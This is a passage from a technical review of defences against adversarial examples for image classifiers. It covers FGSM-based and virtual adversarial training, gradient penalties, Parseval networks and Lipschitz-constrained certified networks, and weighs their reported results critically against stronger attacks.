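The training program computes new FGSM examples at every step, using the network's current weights. Otherwise, the network could learn to resist one fixed set of altered images and stay vulnerable to new ones.

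Training with FGSM has to treat each perturbation as fixed when adjusting the weights. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative does not show how the attack would change with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations that do change smoothly with the weights, such as small rotations, but these improved clean accuracy much less.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested adversarial training on MNIST, using maxout networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. At first, adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Later runs used layers of 1,600 units instead of 240 and stopped training based on the error on adversarial validation images. Four of these five runs reached an error of 0.77% on unaltered images and the fifth reached 0.83%, averaging 0.782%. Without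 adversarial training, the larger network had an error of 1.14%.

At ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The remaining wrong answers had an average confidence of 81.4%, so rejecting low-confidence predictions would not have caught many of them.

In this experiment, FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network caused an error of 19.6% on the defended one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the defended network itself. The difference is only about 170 of the 10,000 test images, but it should have caused more concern than it did, because a good white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) later found that examples from undefended networks often fool networks trained with one-step attacks.

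### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial training works simply because it shows the network more varied images. They trained maxout networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes. A network trained with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. A network trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel misclassified 90.4%, no better than ordinary training.

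Random noise rarely points in a damaging direction. A random pattern of plus and minus signs over 784 pixels matches the FGSM pattern at about half of them, and the chance of matching at more than 60% is less than one in ten million. As in the linear model, the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel, and sometimes the noise even makes the image easier to classify. FGSM instead finds one of the hardest images in the allowed region, so each training step does more to correct the network's weaknesses.

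### Training only on perturbed images

Two papers posted in November 2015 dropped the clean-image half of the loss and trained only on perturbed images. Both started from the min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues later used, and approximated the inner maximum with a single linear step.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, also proposed a new attack. It treats the network's output probabilities as linear around the image and estimates how far away each wrong label is. If p_y is the probability of the true label and p_j that of a wrong one, the shortest ℓ2 change that would make them equal has length

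$$\frac{p_y-p_j}{\|\nabla_x p_j-\nabla_x p_y\|_2}$$

For example, a lead of 0.8 and a gradient difference of length 2 give a distance of 0.4. The attack computes this distance for every wrong label and moves the image towards the nearest one, within the perturbation budget. With ten labels, this takes about ten times as much computation as a step along the loss gradient, so Huang and colleagues used the gradient step for training and the new attack for testing. The table shows accuracy under the new attack.

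| Images and network | ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training | Goodfellow's method | Huang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 1.5 | 7.4% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.5 | 50.1% | 90.4% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.5 | 41.0% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation | 0.5 | 73.8% | 75.4% | 75.9% |

These budgets are fairly small. An ℓ2 change of 1.5 moves each pixel of an MNIST image by about 0.05 if spread evenly, whereas FGSM at ε = 0.25 makes an ℓ2 change of 7. The first row also exaggerates the benefit of both defences by an unknown amount, because the ordinary network had 100 units per hidden layer and the defended ones had 500.

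The last row shows the effect of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to make training easier and is not a defence. It raised the accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, leaving Huang's method only 2.1 points ahead. It seems unlikely that the network became so much more robust. More plausibly, batch normalisation made the one-step attack less effective, but Huang and colleagues ran no multi-step attack that could settle the question.

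They also tried perturbing the values at an inner layer during training, instead of the pixels. On CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, this reduced accuracy under the same attack to 57.4%, well below the accuracy after ordinary training. They found that a small change to the pixels grew much larger by the time it reached the inner layer, so the perturbations used in training were a poor match for those in the test.

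Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, compared training with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, using the best linear step for each norm. For ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes, that step puts the entire allowed change into the pixel with the largest gradient. An ordinary network misclassified some MNIST digits after this one-pixel change.

Their main test used fixed sets of adversarial examples, 1,203 from MNIST and 1,712 from CIFAR-10. They made these with one-step attacks on an ordinary network and kept only the images that fooled it, so its accuracy on both sets was zero. They did not state the perturbation budgets.

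| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, adversarial collection | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, adversarial collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| Trained with ℓ1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| Trained with ℓ2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| Trained with ℓ∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

For the defended networks this is an easy transfer test, because the attacker computed the examples before the defence existed. The ordinary network scored zero because of how Shaham and colleagues chose the images, so the gap between the rows overstates the gain. They also ran new FGSM attacks on each network over a range of perturbation sizes, and the defended networks again did much better than the ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues later objected to one of those results.

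### Virtual adversarial training

All of these methods need the true label to compute the loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) removed that requirement in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* by looking for the small change that most alters the network's own prediction, so their method can also learn from unlabelled images.

They measured the change in prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let p be the predicted distribution over labels for the image x, and let q be the distribution for x + r. Then

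$$D(r) = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}, \qquad r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D(r)$$

If a perturbation changes a two-class prediction from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, D is about 0.23.

An ordinary gradient step cannot find r*. D is zero at r = 0 and can't be negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The direction depends instead on how sharply D curves. For small r,

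$$D(r) \approx \tfrac12\, r^{\top} H r$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The most damaging direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which D curves most steeply. Computing it exactly for every image would take far too long, so Miyato and colleagues approximated it:

1. Compute the prediction for x and choose a random direction d of length 1.
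2. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d and compute the gradient of D there by backpropagation. Since the gradient at r = 0 is zero, this gradient is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d. Multiplying by H stretches the part of d along the steepest direction more than any other part, so d turns towards that direction. Repeating steps 2 and 3 improves the estimate, but one round was enough in their experiments on real images.
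4. Set r = εd and add D(r) to the ordinary loss. For an unlabelled image, D(r) is the only term.

When adjusting the weights, the program treats both r and the original prediction as fixed. The whole calculation takes at most three forward and backward passes through the network.

On MNIST, with every training label available, virtual adversarial training reached a clean test error of 0.637%, compared with 1.11% for ordinary training. Miyato and colleagues' own version of adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations reached 0.788%, close to Goodfellow and colleagues' 0.782%. The gains from virtual adversarial training were larger when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits and the rest of the training images unlabelled, it reduced error from 21.98% to 2.33%. With 1,000 labels, it reduced error from 43.21% to 24.63% on SVHN and from 20.00% to 9.88% on NORB, a set of object photographs.

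These figures measure accuracy on clean images, not accuracy under attack. They show that smoother predictions help a network classify new clean images, but this does not necessarily make it robust. For example, training on random perturbations reduced the error on clean MNIST images to 0.843% in Miyato and colleagues' tests, but it had given almost no protection against FGSM in the earlier noise experiments.

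Later uses of the method fit this reading. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reported the best results at the time for learning from partly labelled SVHN and CIFAR-10 data. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, notes that the perturbations are meant to smooth a network during training, not to make it misclassify images.

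### Penalising the gradient directly

Since one-step adversarial training is close to a penalty on the size of the input gradient, one can also add such a penalty without generating any adversarial examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimised

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had introduced this technique in 1992 as double backpropagation. The program must differentiate the gradient itself, which slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. Adversarial training roughly tripled it.

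Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. They generated FGSM examples from each network at a range of perturbation sizes ε and tested every network on every resulting set of examples. When ε was large, networks trained with the input-gradient penalty were the most accurate on examples from other networks. When ε was at most 0.3, the value used for adversarial training, adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better.

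The white-box results were much less encouraging, and Ross and Doshi-Velez write that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". Examples computed on these networks fooled all the others equally well, so an attacker without access to the defended network could train a similar one and transfer examples from it. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose λ partly by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, which favoured the penalty in their transfer tests.

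Their comparison with defensive distillation exposed another weakness of FGSM tests. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer usually rounded them to zero. FGSM then returned the original image unchanged, which made the network appear robust. Adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled it, as did a targeted version of FGSM that changes the image to make a chosen wrong label more likely.

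Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested two stronger attacks, an iterated version of targeted FGSM and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA), which changes a few pixels at a time. Many of the images that fooled the penalised networks looked like the target digit, so they asked 11 people to label a sample. On MNIST, people chose the target digit for 16.4% of the JSMA images made against the penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. This seems weak evidence for their claim that the penalty is a credible defence, because every image in the sample had fooled the network and people did not choose the target digit for more than 80% of the MNIST images.

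Later evidence was more favourable to input gradient regularization. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay (2019) avoided double backpropagation by estimating the penalty from differences between nearby points. This method trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors. Finlay found the penalty competitive with multi-step adversarial training and supported this with certificates as well as attacks.

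### The grey-image check and the limits of one-step tests

Mądry and colleagues applied their grey-image argument to the 70% accuracy in Shaham and colleagues' fresh FGSM tests at ε = 0.7. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every test image the same grey, so the classifier must give them all the same label. That label is right for at most 11.35% of MNIST test images, the share that show the digit 1, and for 10% of CIFAR-10 test images. True robust accuracy can't exceed these figures, so FGSM must have missed adversarial examples for well over half of the test images.

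FGSM could not produce the grey image because it moves every pixel by the full budget. At ε = 0.7, with values clipped to between 0 and 1, a black pixel ends at 0 or 0.7 and a white one at 1 or 0.3, so neither can end at 0.5. A network can learn to classify the images FGSM produces and still misclassify others within the same budget.

This check needs no gradients and takes almost no compute. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) turned it into a general test by running PGD with no limit on the perturbation, which should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%. One published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, kept some accuracy under this test, a sign that the attack was following misleading gradients.

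The check can refute only claims about large perturbations. MNIST digits remain readable at ε = 0.25, so high accuracy is possible in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues' result therefore passes the check, but this does not show that their network was robust.

For smaller budgets, researchers need a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255:

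| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |

PGD fooled the second network on every image, yet an FGSM test would rank it far above the third. The second network was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, a symptom of what researchers call label leaking. Adding a small random change before the FGSM step made almost no difference, and its accuracy was still 95.0%. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) had reported a similar problem on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on one algorithm's adversarial examples did not learn to resist another's.

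One-step tests can still show that a defence fails, as they did for noise training. A high score on them is stronger evidence of robustness when the budget is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear across it, since FGSM and PGD then find similar examples. But near-linearity can't be assumed, because the defence's training may have made the loss less linear.

Later work partly fixed the usual failure of one-step training, now called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point and taking a step of 1.25ε prevents the collapse at moderate perturbation budgets. *Make Some Noise* (2022) extended this to larger budgets by using more noise, with a tenth of the computation needed to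 generate 10-step PGD examples, though 10-step training still gave higher accuracy under attack and its lead grew with the budget. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) found that the 2020 method also collapsed on MNIST after 50 passes through the training images. An FGSM test like the one from 2014 could easily have missed this failure.

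## Parseval networks: limiting how much each layer can amplify a change

Training on one-step attacks does not guarantee robustness to stronger attacks. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues at Facebook AI Research proposed in 2017, limit the network's Lipschitz constant, and therefore how much any perturbation of a given size can change the network's output. Training them requires no adversarial examples. After each gradient step, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that no hidden layer can greatly amplify a change in its input.

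### Orthonormal rows

Cisse and colleagues thought that finding each layer's spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, at every training step would take too much computation. They instead kept the rows of W close to orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. When the rows are exactly orthonormal, WWᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, and every singular value is 1, so none has to be computed. Mathematicians call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame, hence the networks' name.

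A layer can still amplify a change even if the length of each row is limited. For example, if a layer has 100 identical rows of length 1, an input of length 1 pointing in the same direction produces an output of 1 in each of the 100 units, so the whole output has length 10. Parseval training therefore also makes the rows point in different directions, whereas weight normalisation controls only their lengths.

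If a layer has more outputs than inputs, the rows of its weight matrix can't be orthonormal, because there are more rows than input dimensions. The training update then pushes the columns towards being orthonormal, and the spectral norm still tends to 1.

### Convolutions and residual sums

Orthonormal rows alone do not stop a convolutional layer from amplifying a change. With a one-dimensional filter of width 2k + 1, a typical input value appears in 2k + 1 patches, which can multiply the length of a change by √(2k+1). Cisse and colleagues cancel this by multiplying the layer's output by 1/√(2k+1), or about 0.58 for a filter of width 3.

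The derivation covers only one-dimensional inputs. In an image, a 3 × 3 filter uses each pixel in nine patches, so the same argument requires a factor of 1/3 rather than 1/√3. With 1/√3, the bound is √3 for each layer and 243 for a chain of ten such layers. The true constant may be far smaller, but the proof no longer guarantees that it is at most 1.

Residual networks need another change, because each sum of a block's input and output can double the Lipschitz constant. A Parseval network takes a weighted average instead:

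$$n(x) = \alpha_1 n_1(x) + \alpha_2 n_2(x), \qquad \alpha_1,\alpha_2 \ge 0,\quad \alpha_1+\alpha_2 = 1$$

If n₁ and n₂ each have a constant of at most 1, so does their average. The network learns the two α values by gradient descent. After each step, the training program replaces them with the nearest pair that meets the conditions. It does this by subtracting the same amount from both and setting any negative result to zero. For example, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4, while 1.3 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.

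These constraints apply to the hidden layers, while the last layer, which produces the scores, has only weight decay to keep its weights small. Even if every hidden constraint held exactly, the whole network's Lipschitz constant could be as large as the last layer's spectral norm.

### The training loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a small batch of images and compute the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights W and the averaging coefficients α.
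2. Take an ordinary gradient step on both.
3. For each hidden layer, move W towards orthonormal rows with the update W ← (1+β)W − βWWᵀW.
4. Return the α values of each averaging layer to the allowed set.

The update in step 3 comes from a penalty on the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. Minimising that penalty fully after every gradient step would be slow and could move the weights far from where the gradient step had put them, so Cisse and colleagues take a single small step to reduce it. They save more time in large fully connected layers by applying the update to a random 30% of the rows, but the full update takes little time in convolutional layers.

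Its effect is easiest to see on the singular values. Any matrix can be written as W = USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal and holds the singular values. Then WWᵀW = US³Vᵀ, so the update leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value s separately:

$$s \;\to\; (1+\beta)s - \beta s^3 = s + \beta s(1-s^2)$$

Each update moves positive singular values toward 1. With β = 0.0003, the setting for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one update changes a singular value of 1.5 by 0.0003 × 1.5 × (1 − 2.25), or about −0.00056, to 1.49944. If nothing else moved the weights, bringing it down to 1.01 would take about 5,600 updates, or about 14 passes through the CIFAR training images in batches of 128. Training lasted for 200 passes.

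But the ordinary gradient step also changes the weights at every update, and an upward push of only 0.00007 per update is enough to hold a singular value at 1.1. The constraint is therefore soft, and the network can keep stretching a direction if that consistently reduces the loss. The drift seems to have been small. Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of two layers in a fully connected CIFAR-10 network and found them tightly clustered around 1, whereas ordinary training spread them widely.

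Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that with β = 1/2 the same formula is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, named after Björck and Bowie. When a singular value is near 1, each update multiplies its remaining error by about 1 − 2β. At β = 0.0003, 99.94% of the error remains after each update. At β = 1/2 the factor is zero, and convergence is very fast. For example, a singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four updates. Larger singular values may not converge to 1 at this setting, so one first rescales the matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1. An exact result would still require several updates after every gradient step. Stopping early leaves the matrix close to orthogonal but does not strictly limit the Lipschitz constant.

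### The original tests

Cisse and colleagues tested wide residual networks, which have fewer but wider layers than standard residual networks. They had 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 16 for SVHN. The ordinary networks used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout. For adversarial training, the team replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples whose perturbations varied in size.

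The only attack was FGSM. The team measured its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), so a lower number means a larger perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Training | Network | Clean | 50 dB | 45 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
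| CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | Ordinary | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | Parseval | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean images | Ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean images | Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | Ordinary | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
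| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | Parseval | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
| SVHN | Clean images | Ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 95.18 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| SVHN | Clean images | Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 96.19 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones at every attack strength on all three datasets. The largest gap was on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB, where the Parseval networks scored 55.41% and the ordinary ones 44.62%. The gains on SVHN were about one percentage point or less.

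The comparison is less favourable to Parseval networks when both networks are adversarially trained. On CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, the Parseval network scored 39.56% and the ordinary one 51.78%. The Parseval network even did slightly worse at that strength than it had without adversarial training. The paper nevertheless recommends combining the two methods against strong perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the combination did beat Parseval training alone, but the ordinary adversarially trained network was still slightly ahead of it at 33 dB. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so the CIFAR-100 result could be due to chance in a single training run.

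Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks were better on clean images for every dataset, but on SVHN they scored 98.13%, against 98.38% for ordinary networks. The researchers also tested networks with orthonormal rows and ordinary residual sums. At 33 dB, these scored 61.38% on CIFAR-10 and 32.99% on CIFAR-100, both below the ordinary networks. The weighted averages therefore seem to matter, as the theory would suggest.

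At 33 dB on CIFAR-10, Parseval training raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 1.9 points, and adversarial training raised it by 17.7. The comparison favours adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network was tested on the same kind of one-step attack it had trained on. Still, there is little evidence here that the weight constraint alone gave much protection against the larger perturbations.

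Fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units gave similar results. Parseval training beat weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and worked best when combined with adversarial training on MNIST. Parseval networks also needed fewer passes through the training images to reach a given accuracy. This and the better clean accuracy on CIFAR are advantages, but neither is evidence of robustness.

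### Converting decibels to pixel budgets

Most later work gives ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255, so the decibel figures need converting. FGSM moves each of the n input values by ε. Ignoring clipping, the perturbation has length ε√n. If r is the root-mean-square input value, the image has length r√n, and therefore

$$\varepsilon = r\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

The size of the budget depends on how the inputs were scaled. For pixels between 0 and 1, r is around 0.5. Cisse and colleagues also normalised the CIFAR images to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they measured the ratio after this step, r is about 1 in the new units, but each unit equals about 0.25 on the original scale, so the budget is half as large.

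| Assumption | 50 dB | 45 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1, r = 0.5 | 0.4/255 | 0.7/255 | 1.3/255 | 2.9/255 |
| Normalised pixels, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.6/255 | 1.4/255 |

The strongest attack in the results table thus had a budget of roughly 1.4/255 to 3/255. At 50 dB the change is less than half a brightness step under either assumption, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would remove it. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 corresponds to about 24 dB at r = 0.5, or 18 dB with normalised pixels, which is much stronger than any attack in the table.

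The constraint also doesn't match the attack's norm, because orthonormal rows limit sensitivity to ℓ2 changes, while FGSM in this test used an ℓ∞ budget. For example, if a unit has 3,072 equal weights and its row has an ℓ2 length of 1, each weight is about 0.018. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the same direction changes that unit's output by about 55ε. The ℓ2 constraint permits this because the whole perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 55ε.

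*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives a margin certificate for any ℓp norm, provided the Lipschitz constant uses the same norm. The constraint for ℓ∞ would keep the sum of the absolute weights in each row at or below 1. Cisse and colleagues described this constraint but tested only the ℓ2 version.

At 33 dB and r = 0.5, the FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 0.62. Guaranteeing a prediction against every change of that length would require the true label's score to lead the others by 0.88 times the network's Lipschitz constant. Cisse and colleagues report neither the constants nor the leads, so none of their accuracies is guaranteed. The accuracies are upper bounds from a one-step attack. Cisse and colleagues did not run the multi-step version of FGSM described in their paper, which would have given a tighter bound.

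### Repeat tests with stronger attacks

Other researchers have since run multi-step attacks on their own Parseval networks, usually as a baseline for a new defence. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) applied Parseval training to four existing networks and attacked them with PGD, using ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. It also used DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which search for the smallest successful ℓ2 change. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats from there. Each table cell gives the result before and after Parseval training, and larger distances are better.

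| Network | Clean accuracy | DeepFool distance | Carlini and Wagner distance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.31% → 98.32% | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 1.19% → 1.18% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.02% → 99.10% | 1.48 → 1.50 | 1.40 → 1.58 | 26.17% → 23.06% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 79.74% → 80.48% | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 21.34% → 27.91% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 89.64% → 88.20% | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 34.41% → 36.59% |

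Parseval training brought modest gains on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and almost none elsewhere. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD stayed the same or fell. Testing with a weak attack such as FGSM can be misleading. On the fully connected network, Parseval training raised accuracy at the smallest FGSM budget from 72.76% to 77.44%, although the DeepFool distance did not improve.

This is not an entirely fair test of the method. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks instead of training new ones, and they used a β of 0.0001 for MNIST. At that setting, halving a small deviation from orthonormality takes about 3,500 updates, so a short run may have barely imposed the constraint. They were also promoting a rival defence, which did much better in the same tests.

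In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) trained 18-layer residual Parseval networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. They changed the training recipe by raising β to 0.01 (about 33 times the original value), updating every row, and fixing both averaging coefficients at 0.5. Each change should make the constraint firmer or at least no weaker. Parseval training again improved clean accuracy. Under FGSM and DeepFool attacks, the most robust networks combined Parseval training with the team's own method, which limits how abruptly the distances between classes change from one layer to the next.

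Lassance's doctoral thesis, *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), added the multi-step test that the original paper lacked. PGD took 20 steps of 0.002 within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which the thesis equates with about 33 dB. Under this attack, median accuracy was 1.18% for the ordinary network and 1.72% for the Parseval network. Combining Parseval training with Lassance's method raised median accuracy to only 5.6%.

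This is the clearest evidence against Parseval training as a defence, because the perturbations were about as large as those in the last column of the original results, where the CIFAR-10 Parseval network kept 69.10% accuracy under FGSM. The attack may not explain the whole drop, since the two networks differ and Lassance trained without the usual random crops and flips. Lassance's network also had batch normalisation before its convolutions, which multiplies each channel by a factor that can exceed 1, so constraining the convolutional weights did not limit how much the whole network could amplify a change.

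The gain under FGSM was also smaller. On CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, Lassance's ordinary network scored 20.5% and the Parseval network 22.0%, a gain of 1.5 points compared with the 6.7 that Cisse and colleagues had found. A transfer test was somewhat more encouraging. On CIFAR-10 examples made against a network with Lassance's own defence, the ordinary network scored 61.49% and the Parseval network 68.21%. On examples made against a network that combined both defences, they scored 72.51% and 73.87%.

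Tests on randomly corrupted images don't support Parseval networks either. Lassance tested 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixel noise, and divided each network's error on the corrupted images by its error on clean ones. This ratio was higher for the Parseval network than for the ordinary one on 14 of the 15, partly because the Parseval network's clean error, the divisor, was lower (10.3% against 11.9%). On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the Parseval network was less accurate even on clean images, at 48.1% against 52.1%, and Lassance had trouble finding a suitable β.

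These results have barely changed how surveys describe the method. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still lists Parseval networks, alongside defensive distillation, among changes that make a model more resilient.

### Penalising only the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato proposed a related method in 2017, spectral norm regularisation. It adds the squared spectral norm of every layer to the training loss:

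$$L(\theta,x,y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a layer has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5. Weight decay shrinks all three in proportion, because the sum of a matrix's squared weights equals the sum of its squared singular values. Parseval training lowers the 3 and raises the 0.5. The spectral norm penalty acts only on the 3.

The method estimates the largest singular value by power iteration, which virtual adversarial training also uses to find its direction. The program multiplies a random vector by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. If the singular values are 3 and 1, the part of the vector in the most-stretched direction grows ninefold relative to the other part in each round. Because the weights change slowly, the program can keep the vector from one training step to the next and run only one round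 per step. But an unfinished power iteration gives an estimate that is too low, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

Yoshida and Miyato mainly wanted to improve accuracy on new clean images. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a spectral norm penalty as a defence against ℓ∞ attacks on a small MNIST network, and it did poorly. Later methods used the idea in other forms. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and others introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its estimated norm instead of adding a penalty. LiResNet, a residual network designed for certification, estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block by power iteration and penalises the product of these constants.

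### Networks with a strict limit

Parseval networks enforce their constraint only approximately, but later designs ensure that no layer's Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 at any point in training. Brau and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

One way to keep a layer's spectral norm at most 1 is to learn an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula that guarantees the limit. An example is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. The matrix θ − θᵀ changes sign when transposed, and the exponential of any such matrix is orthogonal. In the 2 × 2 case, W is a rotation, and training changes its angle. The Cayley networks of Trockman and Kolter (2021) use a different formula that also produces orthogonal matrices. AOL layers, by Prach and Lampert (2022), rescale θ just enough to guarantee the limit without making it exactly orthogonal.

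An orthogonal filter matrix does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Several designs therefore use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix multiplication for each frequency. The convolution's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 exactly when each of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1. This exact condition replaces the conservative patch-counting argument behind the 1/√(2k+1) factor.

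The other way is to start with orthogonal weights and update them only within the set of orthogonal matrices. Cisse and colleagues considered this in 2017 but rejected it as too slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made it practical for networks with up to two billion weights. Each training step multiplies W by the exponential of a matrix with small entries. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors still build up, so the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data.

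LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on one channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. It replaces ReLU, which discards differences between negative inputs, with a function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

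With a strict limit on amplification, a certificate can be computed from one ordinary run of the network. The certified radius still depends on the winning label's lead, so training must also enlarge the leads. One common loss penalises every image whose true label leads by less than √2Λε, the lead required to certify budget ε. Parseval networks were trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with no term that sets a target lead relative to Λ.

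### Certified accuracy and its cost

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues collected for designs with such limits. Lai and colleagues designed BRONet, and its figures here differ slightly from those for the version they attacked with AutoAttack. The last three columns give certified accuracy at different ℓ2 budgets.

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
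|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026), smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
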